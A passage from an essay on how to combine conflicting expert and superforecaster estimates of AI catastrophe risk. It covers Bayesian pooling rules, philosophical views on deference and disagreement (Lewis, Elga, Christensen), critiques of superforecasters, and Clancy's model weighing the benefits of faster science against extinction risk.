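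### Treating each estimate as evidence

The Bayesian alternative is to treat a group's estimate like any other evidence. The reader starts with their own odds and multiplies them by

P(the group reports x | catastrophe) ÷ P(the group reports x | no catastrophe)

This is the method Goldman applied to two experts who share a belief, extended to experts who report probabilities.

The combined estimate need not be the average, or even fall between the two estimates. *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) uses the same credences as Beatrice's and Adam's, 0.4 and 0.8, for which a rule called Upco gives about 0.73, while averaging gives 0.6. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) introduced Upco as a simpler substitute for full Bayesian updating. Upco multiplies the odds, which is right if the two people have independent evidence and began at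 0.5. It would be wrong for Adam and Beatrice, who had already shared their evidence. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) likewise makes the choice of rule depend on whether opinions rest on shared or private information.

When two groups begin from a shared prior other than 50%, Tammet and colleagues divide the product of their odds by the prior odds, so that the prior counts only once. A reader can allow for overlapping evidence by giving each group an exponent w:

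O = prior odds × (o₁ ÷ prior odds)^w × (o₂ ÷ prior odds)^w

An exponent of 1 treats the groups' evidence as independent. An exponent of 1/2 counts each group's evidence at half strength, which is appropriate if both groups repeat the same evidence. The table applies these exponents to the XPT's extinction medians of 0.38% and 3%.

| Shared prior | Independent evidence (w = 1) | Partial overlap (w = 3/4) | Complete overlap (w = 1/2) |
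|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.5% | 3.5% | 1.07% |
| 1% | 1.15% | 1.1% | 1.07% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.34% | 1.07% |
| 50% | 0.012% | 0.11% | 1.07% |

If both groups started at 0.1%, each must have found reasons to worry, and combining two independent sets of reasons gives an answer above both estimates. If they started at 10%, both found reassurance, and the answer is below both estimates. If their evidence overlaps completely, the starting probability cancels out and the answer is the geometric average of the two estimates. The same two medians can therefore support anything from about 0.01% to 10%, depending on judgments about the starting probability and the overlap in evidence that can't be read from the XPT's results.

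The assumption of a shared prior is doubtful, since the two sides in FRI's follow-up study seem to have started from different views of how the world changes. Bradley has a method for cases where priors differ. He illustrates it with an investor who hires an accountant to examine a company's books. The investor trusts the accountant to read the books correctly but knows more about the company's background. The investor should therefore adopt only the factor by which the books changed the accountant's odds, and multiply their own prior odds by it.

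FRI's follow-up study gives a rough idea of what this would mean for AI. The skeptics rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which multiplied their odds by 1.2, and the concerned group fell from 25% to 20%, which multiplied theirs by 0.75. A reader who started at 5% would move to 5.9% by applying the skeptics' factor or to 3.8% by applying the concerned group's. These factors reflect only what participants learned during the study, not the years of reading that made many in the concerned group worried.

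The reader must also judge how each group tends to answer. Easwaran and colleagues imagine a basketball fan asking an over-optimistic fellow fan whether their team will win. If the friend would say 60% without any special reason for confidence, hearing 60% should not change the fan's own estimate, so 60% is the break-even point. A reader who thinks selection alone would lead AI safety leaders to say 25% should give their report of 25% no weight. If the reader thinks selection alone would produce 15%, the reader should multiply their own odds of a catastrophe by 1.9. Nobody has measured the safety leaders' break-even point.

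Full Bayesian updating requires a probability for every combination of reports the groups might have given. Bradley says that people who do this have to be "cognitive super-Humans". *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) calls the method computationally intractable in full generality, because it must account for every dependence between the experts. Upco is a simpler rule, and *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that laypeople can sometimes use it to resolve disagreements between experts. For AI risk, they would first have to establish how much of the groups' evidence is independent.

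A reader who can't make these judgments could keep a range instead of a single number. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) describes a method that represents one person's 20% and another's 40% as the interval from 20% to 40%. For the XPT groups, the interval would be 0.38% to 3%. This approach requires no weights, and it fits Lewis's advice to have little confidence in any answer when experts disagree. But the reader still has to decide which groups to include, and adding the safety leaders would raise the upper end to 25%, however little the reader trusted them.

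## Does choosing a group bring one's own judgment back in?

Even a reader who gives a range instead of a single number has to decide which groups belong in it. This leads to an objection to modest epistemology as a whole. Applied to AI catastrophe, it goes like this:

1. A modest person should adopt the experts' view in place of their own.
2. The groups that could count as experts on AI catastrophe disagree.
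3. No neutral test ranks those groups.
4. A modest person therefore has to rank them by private judgment.
5. Private judgment is what people adopt modesty to avoid, so modesty fails on this question.

The groups disagree, and there are some neutral tests for choosing between them. For example, anyone can look up which group forecast the XPT's AI questions better, whatever they themselves think about the risk. But Goldman's kinds of evidence favor different groups, and no neutral test shows how much each kind should count, so readers lack an overall ranking.

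A modest person who refuses to rank the groups and follows Lewis's advice to have little confidence in any answer still uses some private judgment. If they listen to superforecasters and machine-learning researchers but not to bishops or novelists, they have already chosen to ignore some people's opinions about AI.

Whether this defeats modesty depends on how strong a version someone holds. *Against Modesty's Bailey* argues that people conflate two claims. It accepts the weaker claim, that other people's opinions are evidence. It rejects the much stronger claim that nobody may disagree much with an expert consensus without citing specific information the experts lack. Someone who holds only the weaker claim is not committed to giving up private judgment.

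Lewis holds something close to the stronger claim, but even he says that people must start with some idea of what makes others their peers or superiors, and of which field a question belongs to. They can revise these assumptions later. He compares this to scientific instruments, which now supply much of what people know about the world, although people first had to trust their own senses. So the need for some private judgment doesn't refute him. The more important questions are how much judgment the choice of group requires, and whether people are any better at it than at judging the risk itself.

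### Yudkowsky and Habryka on judging the experts

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about when people should think they may be able to do something unusually well. In one of its opening examples, a doctor tells a patient to eat less and exercise, while some economics bloggers recommend a diet that involves eating a lot of flavourless, high-calorie food at particular times of day. The book also discusses trusting the economist Scott Sumner over the Bank of Japan.

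The immodest view requires two claims to be true. The first is that institutions often reward something other than being right, so a careful outsider could do better than the recognised experts on many subjects. The second is that a careful outsider can tell which subjects those are. Someone who knows that many experts are wrong, but not which ones, still has no reason to bet against any particular consensus.

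A reader who took Yudkowsky's side in an online discussion argued that all trust in experts depends on this sort of private judgment, and that people are right to trust even mathematics journals only because they know something about where past advances came from and what incentives mathematicians have. Another reader replied that people easily recognise who has status in a field, and that high-status people are right often enough to be worth following, but admitted that it is much harder to see who brings a field closer to the truth. Status is little help in choosing whom to trust on AI catastrophe, because each candidate group has high status with a different audience.

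Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, accepts much of the theory behind modesty but expects people to apply it badly. In a 2018 public discussion with Lewis, he argued that general reasoning skills can matter more than experience of a subject. He would trust a modern physicist who has seen only one building go up over a builder from before modern physics who has put up many to construct the next one, because the physicist understands why arches stand. When the question was whether cold fusion is possible, he was torn between trusting an average physicist and trusting a superforecaster who had a week to study it.

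Superforecasters and alignment researchers could both claim to be the experts to defer to. Superforecasters have general reasoning skills, while alignment researchers say they have a theory that explains how advanced AI systems will behave. A reader can't choose between them without judging whether that theory is any good.

Habryka also thinks people should give more weight to opinions when they can see how someone reached them. He and Lewis discussed whether Iraq had chemical weapons. Habryka would change his mind substantially if a friend with good methods looked into this and explained the reasoning, even though the friend would be only one of thousands of people with a view. Lewis called this parochial, because specialists in Middle Eastern security presumably have reasons too, and the fact that Habryka hasn't heard them doesn't make them worse.

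Habryka's last worry was that people who mostly watch one another can all go wrong together, as in a market panic. Computer models of scientific inquiry give this some support. In one comparison, simulated scientists used accurate track records to identify experts. Those who also moved their beliefs towards the experts' ended up less accurate than those who didn't, and worse at recognising the real experts, because they settled too early on the opinions of a few.

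### Lewis's replies

Lewis concedes that picking experts is hard and that people can "gerrymander" them to reach the conclusion they wanted, and gives belief in God as an example. Most people worldwide believe in God, but philosophers and people with higher IQs are less likely to. Philosophers of religion, who have studied the arguments most closely, mostly do believe, at least in the United States. Someone can therefore get either answer by choosing which group to defer to.

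He still thinks most people do better by deferring, because the typical person is neither a superforecaster nor a specialist. When someone dismisses a group of experts as biased, he asks how that person is any better. Economists' politics may distort their views on the minimum wage, but amateurs have politics too and know less economics. If a group is too biased to trust, he advises finding the next-best group. A reader who discounts alignment researchers because people already worried about AI chose that field would therefore turn to machine-learning researchers or forecasters before falling back on a private estimate.

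Lewis also says that disagreement is not a reason to stop treating someone as a peer. Someone whose three reasons for a conclusion don't persuade an apparent peer should, he says, lose some confidence in the reasons rather than think less of the peer. Otherwise, a crank who thinks there are no more real numbers than whole numbers could conclude that all mathematicians are fools. When asked about AI, Lewis accepted that his view might require people to move towards the more sceptical AI researchers even when their own reading of the arguments points the other way.

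A critic objected that everyone thinks less of a person who denies an obvious truth. If that mistake is a reason to trust the person less on the next question, it seems it should also count on the question where they made it. Lewis answered that nearly everyone agrees about obvious truths, so trusting the person less is based on more than one person's opinion. This seems right, but nothing about AI catastrophe is obvious in that way. A reader who decides an expert can't be good at this because she puts the risk at 0.1% is relying only on their own estimate.

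Lewis suggests that people who believe they have a decisive argument can test it by making it public and seeing whether experts change their minds. FRI's follow-up study was close to such a test, and neither side persuaded the other.

### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

Philosophers have tried to state precisely what is wrong with the crank's dismissal of mathematicians. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, proposes a principle he calls Independence. Under this principle, people deciding whether to change their belief about a claim in light of someone else's should not use the reasoning behind their own belief to judge how much the other person's is worth.

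He gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and have been right equally often in the past. One gets $43 and the other $45. The friend who got $43 can't fairly argue that the other must have made a mistake because the answer is $43, and should become much less confident in his own answer.

But suppose he had worked the sum out on paper and checked it several times on a calculator, and his friend said she had too. Two people who do that almost never get different answers, so something odd must have happened. He knows that he isn't joking or drunk, but he can't be as sure that she isn't. Christensen thinks he may then keep most of his confidence without breaking the principle, because he could have planned this reasoning before he saw the bill.

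Under this principle, a reader can fairly discount superforecasters because some XPT participants admit they answered carelessly, or alignment researchers because of how people enter the field, but not either group because its estimate seems absurd.

Repeated disagreement can also be a fair reason to discount a source. In another of Christensen's examples, 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate, the other 1% are almost always wrong, and a person has excellent reason to think their own is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on a single fact, either could be mistaken, but if the two disagree on 17 unrelated facts in a row, the stranger's is almost certainly one of the bad ones, because two good almanacs would disagree on any given fact at most about 4% of the time. This inference requires the facts to be unrelated. A superforecaster and an alignment researcher who disagree about ten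 questions on AI risk may have one underlying disagreement that affects all ten answers.

The exact wording of the principle is still in dispute. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives counterexamples to the principle and defends a revised version.

### Elga's limit on neutral assessment

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the "equal weight view", which is close to Lewis's, and then explains why it might not apply to the hardest disputes. On this view, when people learn that an adviser disagrees with them, they should give themselves the same chance of being right that they would have given, before thinking the issue through, for a disagreement in those circumstances. Two people who expected to be equally reliable should each think there is a 50% chance that the other is right.

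His argument involves two friends who judge a long series of races without learning the results. Suppose one of them assumes a 70% chance of being right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, that friend will expect to have been right in about 70, and will conclude that they are the better judge. This is absurd, because the friends can't learn who won the races by comparing their verdicts.

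Elga then considers Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. If they disagreed about a multiplication problem, Ann could set her own calculation aside and judge Beth by Beth's training and past results. She can't do this with abortion, because she also thinks Beth is wrong about whether people have souls, what rights they have and how doctors should treat dying infants, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too.

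Ann could try to set all of those opinions aside as well. Elga says this would remove so much of her moral outlook that there would be no fact about what she thought of Beth's reliability. She might know that Beth is good at mathematics, but they also disagree about whether skill at mathematics is a sign of good moral judgment. Without a neutral opinion of Beth, Ann gets no guidance from the equal weight view.

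Elga accepts that people will therefore defer most to advisers who already share their views on closely related matters. He still expects this approach to require more deference than most people show, because even members of the same political or scientific circle disagree about some things.

Christensen doubts that Ann would have nothing left to go on, since she would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks the reason to compromise weakens gradually as a disagreement extends to more beliefs. He proposes that people revise their beliefs to the extent that they have strong independent reason to think the other person is just as reliable. Under this rule, nobody has to compromise with a man in a foil hat who claims that nearly everyone is deluded, because he disputes so many beliefs that hardly any remain as grounds for thinking him reliable.

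Readers have good independent evidence that superforecasters and AI researchers are each competent at something, which they lack for the man in the foil hat. Christensen's rule would therefore require a reader with a firm opinion on AI risk to move some way towards each group's view. The rule is less useful to someone who distrusts their own opinion and wants to know which group to defer to.

### Is AI risk this entangled?

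A reader can use superforecasters' Brier scores and the way FRI recruited them without relying on any opinion about AI risk. But the reader's opinion about which skills matter for predicting an AI catastrophe depends partly on their opinion about AI, just as Ann's opinion about who reasons well on moral questions depends on her morals. If AI is one more technology that the world will absorb slowly, people who have forecast well by expecting slow change are the right people to ask. If advanced AI is more like the arrival of a new and more capable species, that experience may mislead them.

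In FRI's follow-up study, each side gave the most weight to a change of mind among people like themselves. This fits Elga's account, since both sides behaved as if agreement with them was part of how they decided whose opinion counted.

But the groups agree on far more than Ann and Beth do. Both sides in that study expected very capable AI this century, and the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report took the difficulty of alignment at least as seriously as he did. Elga says that two people who share a significant part of their outlook may well consider each other peers, or nearly so, on the rest. If so, he says, they must give each other's views significant weight.

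The answer also depends on the part of the question. Forecasts of AI progress are easy to separate from the dispute about catastrophe, because they can be checked within a few years and both sides accept the results. Forecasts of how governments would respond to a dangerous system are harder to separate, because they depend on how capable the forecaster expects the system to be. Forecasts of what such a system would try to do are the hardest, because the two sides disagree about how relevant evidence from present systems is. AI risk as a whole lies somewhere between the multiplication problem and abortion.

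Unlike Ann, a newcomer with no worked-out view of AI has little reasoning to set aside and can be quite neutral, but knows too little about the groups to judge them well. Learning more usually means reading the groups' arguments, and anyone who does that will begin to find some of them convincing.

### Larsen's case against deferring to superforecasters

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argues that superforecasters' views on AI risk should lead people to make "basically no update" to their own. He lists four main reasons for deferring to anyone and concludes that none applies to superforecasters. The last column of the table discusses whether each judgment respects Christensen's principle.

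| Reason to defer | Why Larsen thinks it doesn't apply | Does his judgment rely on his view of AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A good record in exactly this subject | Superforecasters repeatedly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks | Not for the record itself, but partly for how much it matters |
| Strong selection for true beliefs about the subject | Selection is far weaker than for mathematicians or physicists | Hardly |
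| Consistently correct arguments about the subject | Superforecasters mostly point out that new technologies rarely cause extinction, which he considers the wrong comparison | Yes |
| Much greater intelligence, and probable honesty | Their selection for intelligence is no stronger a reason than a perfect score on an American college entrance exam | No |

Larsen adds that he has talked to only a few superforecasters, and that they seemed smart and reasonable but didn't know much about AI. A former Metaculus employee recalled that forecasters often knew almost nothing about the arguments for AI risk and had no interest in them. This may be true of many forecasters, but FRI's skeptics studied the arguments at length and still weren't persuaded.

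Another participant in the discussion, who thinks superforecasters deserve more weight, called Larsen's reasoning somewhat circular because he dismisses superforecasters using his own view of good reasoning about AI, which they disagree with. The critic would start from the superforecasters' estimate and move it towards that of specialists who had forecast AI better, though somebody would need to work out how far. The critic also thought that when no group is clearly expert, people are far too quick to conclude that their own opinion deserves more weight.

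Larsen agreed that he was using his own views to dismiss the superforecasters' views but denied that this was circular. He said that people who keep making correct arguments deserve deference, and that each person has to judge for themselves whether an argument is correct. In his view, superforecasters fail that test, though they might pass others. He also said that he mainly disagreed with them about which base rate to use, because he thinks AI is more like a new species than an ordinary technology.

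His answer fairly describes how people come to trust one another. A student who keeps finding that a teacher's arguments hold up has good reason to believe the teacher's other conclusions. But the student breaks Christensen's principle by using that reason to dismiss people who disagree. The comparison of AI with a new species is itself in dispute, and a superforecaster could dismiss Larsen in the same way by comparing AI with ordinary technology.

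Larsen still has a decent case without the judgment about arguments. Superforecasters did worse than experts on the XPT's AI questions, which is a neutral reason to trust them less on the speed of AI progress. But it doesn't justify ignoring them on whether institutions would contain a dangerous system. His standards, if applied strictly, would also rule out deferring to alignment researchers, who have no track record on catastrophe either and whose field can't yet check most of its conclusions. Larsen might accept this, because he thinks people should defer less in general and report their own reasoning, even if they are wrong more often as a result.

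Another exchange in the same discussion shows how easily readers bring their own judgment back in. Someone pointed out that Good Judgment has published 17 superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith's report, so people could check their arguments directly. A participant looked at the page on whether misaligned systems would cause enormous damage and found it "obviously crazy".

Elga discusses this kind of reaction. If a diner calculates their share of a modest bill as $28 and a friend says $280, the diner may trust the lower answer because they already knew that answers that look insane are usually wrong. But if the friend finds $28 equally insane, and each of them has been right in about half of such disputes, the diner should give the two answers even odds. Superforecasters may find predictions of AI takeover just as strange, but no past dispute about an AI takeover shows whose sense of what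 is absurd is more reliable.

### Deferring about whom to defer to

A modest person could ask researchers who study forecasting, or philosophers who study expertise, which group to trust, since they might know better than a layperson. But these advisers also disagree, so the person needs another adviser to choose between them, and so on.

People also disagree about how much anyone should defer. The Alignment Forum's *Modest Epistemology* reports that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about this, and that their disagreement played a role in their well-known debate about AI. Both accept Aumann's result that perfectly rational people would come to agree. Yudkowsky sees little reason to move towards the opinion of someone who isn't rational, while Hanson thinks that even irrational people gain by moving towards each other's opinions.

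The regress is not necessarily a serious problem, because each step can narrow the gap between the possible answers. In the XPT, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts, a gap of 9.9 points. Suppose one adviser would give superforecasters 80% of the weight in a linear average and another would give them 20%. Their answers would be 4.1% and 10.0%, a gap of 5.9 points. If a second pair of advisers weighted the first two 80/20 and 20/80, the gap would fall to about 3.6 points, and a third pair doing the same with the second would bring it to about 2.1. A person's choice of adviser would then matter much less than a direct choice between superforecasters and experts.

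This works only if the advisers at every step are willing to compromise. Larsen would give superforecasters almost no weight, and someone who thinks alignment researchers resemble theologians might give those researchers almost none, so consulting these two advisers would hardly reduce the gap. The person also has to choose which advisers to consult.

Lewis suggests looking for a third party who has heard both sides. His example is the question, in the early 1940s, of whether bombs many times more powerful than existing ones were possible. He imagines that most explosives experts would have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. An outsider who couldn't follow the physics could still have noticed that the American and German governments both acted as if the physicists were right. Lewis also suggests checking whether members of one group adopt the other's view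 after talking to them. On AI, superforecasters' views have moved closer to those of experts on the speed of progress, but hardly at all on catastrophe, so this test favours neither group overall.

There is also a logical problem at the top of the regress. Suppose a person's rule is to move towards their peers' opinions. If a peer says that people should never do this, following the rule means partly giving it up. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concludes that people should move towards their peers' opinions on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. Lewis makes a similar exception for the rules of modesty and admits that it is inelegant.

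That exception, for questions about the nature of disagreement, stops modesty from undermining itself, but it doesn't settle which group to defer to. Whether superforecasters or alignment researchers are better judges of AI risk is an ordinary factual question about those people, so the exception doesn't cover it.

### Fixing the criteria before seeing the numbers

A reader can also write down what makes a group trustworthy before looking at what each group believes. They might, for example, decide to give most weight to whichever group has forecast AI progress best, exclude groups with fewer than 30 respondents, and discount any group whose members joined because of their views on the risk. They would then apply these rules and accept the result. This limits the gerrymandering that Lewis worries about and is a practical way to follow Christensen's principle, since the reader chooses the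 rules without reference to the groups' estimates.

With AI risk, it is hard to set criteria for choosing a group without being swayed by the answer they will lead to. Nearly everyone who knows what the groups are also knows roughly what they think, so a reader who writes "accuracy on past forecasts" or "years spent studying the problem" can already guess whether each criterion will raise or lower the estimate. Someone who hasn't followed the debate could write the criteria instead, but would know less about what makes a good one.

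A reader could also test the rules on other subjects first. A rule that favoured the most experienced specialists would have failed on the atomic bomb, where experience with ordinary explosives was misleading. In a similar example from Lewis, astronomers doubted that spaceflight was possible. They agreed with early rocket scientists about the acceleration a rocket would need, but had no expertise in whether anyone could achieve it. Both cases support deferring to people who understand how a new technology works.

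But people remember these examples because the technology succeeded. The XPT's climate questions, on which the experts did worse than superforecasters, concerned technologies that advanced more slowly than forecast. A fair test would need a list of technologies chosen without knowing how they turned out, which would take much more work than most readers could do.

Even a perfect set of rules wouldn't fully answer the objection, because somebody has to choose them. The rules would replace a private judgment about whether AI will cause a catastrophe with one about what makes people reliable. The second judgment is probably easier, since people get feedback on it whenever a forecast resolves or a doctor's diagnosis turns out to be right.

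### Accepting a smaller role for modesty

The remaining option is to admit that modesty reduces private judgment without removing it. Lewis suggests something like this for cases where it is unclear which experts to consult. People could use their own judgment to decide which considerations matter and how they fit together, then defer to specialists on each one. On spaceflight, for example, they would work out that the answer depended on whether engineers could build a powerful enough rocket, and then ask rocket scientists instead of astronomers.

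For AI, this means asking a different group about each part of the question. The reader still decides how to divide the question and which group knows most about each part, but no longer has to guess the probabilities.

Even crude deference can narrow the range of estimates considerably. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* reports a doctoral researcher's private range, whose top was 18,000 times its bottom. Among the 2026 medians for LEAP's superforecasters, LEAP's experts and the safety leaders, the highest is only about ten times the lowest. These numbers cover different outcomes, and medians hide the disagreement within each group, so the true narrowing is smaller. Still, choosing among a few groups leaves much less room for error than choosing a number freely, unless all the groups are badly wrong.

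This answers the objection by giving up the claim that modesty lets people do without private judgment. Lewis's theory can still hold, because it only requires deference to do better on average than the alternative. But someone who puts the risk at 2% because superforecasters do has made a contestable decision about whom to trust, and saying "the experts say 2%" is misleading because it hides that decision.

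It also means the choice of group shouldn't be final. People who defer to experts can become overconfident that they chose the right ones because they think they are being humble, and may then ignore evidence that they chose badly. For example, a reader who followed superforecasters in 2022 because of their record of forecasting geopolitics should have trusted them less on AI progress once the XPT's benchmark results came in.

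## Does the choice of group matter more than the evidence?

Anyone who adopts a group's estimate should still revise it as AI develops, and what they learn could matter more than which group they chose. Readers can compare the two effects using LEAP's ninth wave, in which FRI asked the panel for the overall probability of an AI catastrophe, and then for the probability if AI progress by 2030 was slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

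According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Those estimates differ by a factor of five, while the panel's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of about two. For a catastrophe by 2030, the experts' medians were 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, a factor of 12.5, while the two groups differed by a factor of three. In written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

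### How far each factor moves the estimate

The table compares the effect of changing the group with the effect of changing what people assume about AI progress. All the estimates are for 2100.

| What changes | Estimate | Lower | Higher | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress: slow to rapid | AI catastrophe, LEAP experts | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Progress: no assumption to rapid | AI catastrophe, LEAP experts | 5% | 10% | 2 |
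| Group: superforecasters to experts | AI catastrophe, LEAP | 2.4% | 5% | 2.1 |
| Group: superforecasters to experts | AI catastrophe, XPT | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Group: superforecasters to experts | AI extinction, XPT | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Progress: no assumption to AGI by 2070 | Extinction, XPT superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 4.4 |
| Progress: no assumption to AGI by 2070 | Extinction, XPT experts | 2% | 6% | 3 |
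| Group: skeptics to concerned | Existential catastrophe, FRI's follow-up study | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |

The factor of five compares two extremes, and readers start somewhere between them. A reader who accepts the experts' current 5% would double it on learning that progress was rapid, or divide it by 2.5 on learning that progress was slow. Either change is about as large as switching between LEAP's two groups. According to Insider.gr, the superforecasters' estimate also roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress, which would bring it to about 4.8%. A typical superforecaster who became certain of rapid progress would therefore almost match the typical expert's current estimate, but the experts' estimate would also have risen, to 10%, so the twofold gap would remain.

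To work out how far the evidence is likely to move an estimate, a reader also needs the probability of each scenario. LEAP doesn't provide this, because it asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* recommends asking for the probability directly.

In the XPT, experts and superforecasters disagreed less when they assumed dramatic progress. Hadshar reports a version of the follow-up question that assumed "transformative AI" by 2070, meaning that the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year. The median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were then 3% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, a factor of three instead of nine. For extinction by 2200, they were 5% and 3%.

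People may also respond less to real evidence than they predict. The XPT's superforecasters said that AGI by 2070 would more than quadruple the risk of extinction, yet LEAP's superforecasters, who expect AGI well before then, put the risk of catastrophe barely higher than the XPT's did. The panels were different, so this isn't a direct test, but it is a reason not to assume that rapid progress would raise superforecasters' estimates as much as their answers suggest.

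The 2% and 10% are also expert opinions. A reader who uses them is relying on LEAP's experts to judge how much rapid progress matters, and another group might judge it differently. The two sides in FRI's follow-up study expected similar technology this century, yet their estimates of the danger still differed by a factor of 167, although FRI had chosen them because they disagreed.

The scenario forecasts are less useful for deciding whether to slow AI down. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* warns that a conditional forecast doesn't answer a causal question. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, that may be partly because companies are racing and governments are regulating them weakly, and both could be dangerous in themselves. A government therefore can't assume that slowing progress would divide the risk by five. A reader who learns that progress has been rapid can still apply the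 experts' full factor of five, because the news also makes a race and weak regulation more likely.

### A study whose conclusion depends on the group

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked whether philanthropists should try to speed up science. He was concerned with engineered pandemics rather than AI. He compared the XPT's 14 biosecurity specialists with the tournament's superforecasters.

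Clancy's model compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. Science makes people richer and healthier, but it also brings forward what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups can design extremely deadly viruses. He estimates from the XPT forecasts that this period would begin around 2037 or 2038. Pausing science for a year would delay it by a year.

He first leaves out extinction. In his preferred version of the model, a year of science is worthwhile as long as the new viruses add less than about 0.13 percentage points to each person's annual risk of death. The experts' forecasts imply an increase of 0.0385 points, and the superforecasters' forecasts imply an increase of 0.0021. These figures differ by a factor of 18, but both are below the threshold, so a year of science is worthwhile on either forecast.

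The result changes once he includes extinction. The experts' median probability that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 was 1%, and the superforecasters' was 0.01%. Clancy wanted the risk in a world that AI had not transformed and that no other disaster had ended. He estimated that the experts gave such a world a 69.9% chance of lasting until 2100, and that the superforecasters gave it 96.35%. Dividing by these raises the experts' figure to 1.43% and leaves the superforecasters' at about 0.01%. He then spreads each over the years between the start of the time of perils and 2100:

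Experts: 1 − (1 − 0.0143)^(1/63) = 0.0229% a year, or 1 in 4,375

Superforecasters: 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(1/62) = 0.00016% a year, or 1 in 625,000

The experts' annual risk is 143 times the superforecasters'. The original forecasts account for a factor of 100. Most of the rest comes from the groups' different opinions about AI. The experts Clancy used for this step gave a 25% chance that the economy would grow by more than 15% in some year this century, while the superforecasters gave 2.75%.

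To weigh this risk against the benefits, Clancy measures the value of humanity's long-run future in years of the present world population's welfare. In his preferred version, a year of science produces benefits worth about 0.030 of such a year on the superforecasters' figures and 0.021 on the experts'. The benefit divided by the annual extinction risk closely approximates the value of the future above which faster science stops being worthwhile. That value is about 19,000 years on the superforecasters' figures and 95 years on the experts'. With a simpler model of health, it rises to about 91,000 and 470 years, respectively.

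Someone who values the future at 1,000 years of present welfare would therefore speed up science if they trusted the superforecasters and pause it if they trusted the experts. Someone who values it at 50 years would speed up science whichever group they trusted. Clancy notes that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of humanity spreading through the galaxy could make the future worth more than a million years of present welfare, in which case a pause would be better on either group's figures. The choice of group changes the decision only for people whose valuation falls between the two thresholds, although that range is very wide.

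### Clancy's reasons for trusting the superforecasters

Clancy prefers the superforecasters' figures partly because XPT participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risks. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. He suggests that people who can predict their opponents' answers probably understand the opposing arguments best.

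Hadshar gives a reason to doubt that this favours superforecasters as a group. They scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting what other superforecasters would say, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so they may just know what their friends think.

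The pattern among the experts is harder to explain that way. The best fifth of experts gave median probabilities of 3% for an AI catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 12% and 3% for AI experts overall. But the best fifth was only five people, and they may just have had typical views.

Clancy also points out that pessimism about one risk went with pessimism about unrelated ones. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural event such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. People's views on AI shouldn't affect their estimates of natural risks, so at least one of these groups seems to have a general bias. Clancy thinks the pessimists are more likely to be biased, because gloomy people may choose to study catastrophes and then get little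 feedback, whereas forecasters who are too optimistic lose points when bad things happen.

This is his best argument, but it doesn't justify adopting the superforecasters' figure. Losing points corrects forecasters' optimism about common events much better than their optimism about events that happen once in a thousand years. The bias he identifies may also be too small to explain the whole gap. The two thirds differed by a factor of 14 on natural disasters, and dividing the biosecurity experts' extinction risk by 14 would still leave it ten times the superforecasters'.

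His remaining evidence is about track records, and he calls it "scant". In one study, academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of development projects two to nine years ahead. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but superforecasters were better at giving a range that contained the result. In another, specialists estimated the chances that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their ranges add up to 2.75 expected attacks, and there was apparently one.

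One attack is weak evidence that the specialists were too pessimistic. If attacks were independent and 2.75 was the right expectation, there would be about a one-in-four chance of seeing one or none. Even if the specialists overestimated the danger by a factor of 2.75, that is much smaller than 143. The study also had no superforecasters to compare the specialists with.

Clancy puts the chance that the superforecasters are right at three in four. That seems a little high given the weaknesses in his evidence, but even a reader who accepts it can't ignore the experts. Weighting the superforecasters' annual extinction risk at 75% and the experts' at 25% gives an average of 0.0058%, about 36 times the superforecasters' figure. This lowers the value of the future at which faster science stops being worthwhile from 19,000 years to about 490.

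Clancy makes two more allowances. If the experts are right, he thinks there is a 50% chance that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, so a pause would come too late. He also thinks there is a 50% chance that faster science would reduce the risk by producing defences sooner. This leaves a probability of about 6% that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. He declines to turn this into an expected value because he distrusts models that go far beyond historical experience. Instead, he recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals, each with its own policies.

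### Where the groups favour the same action

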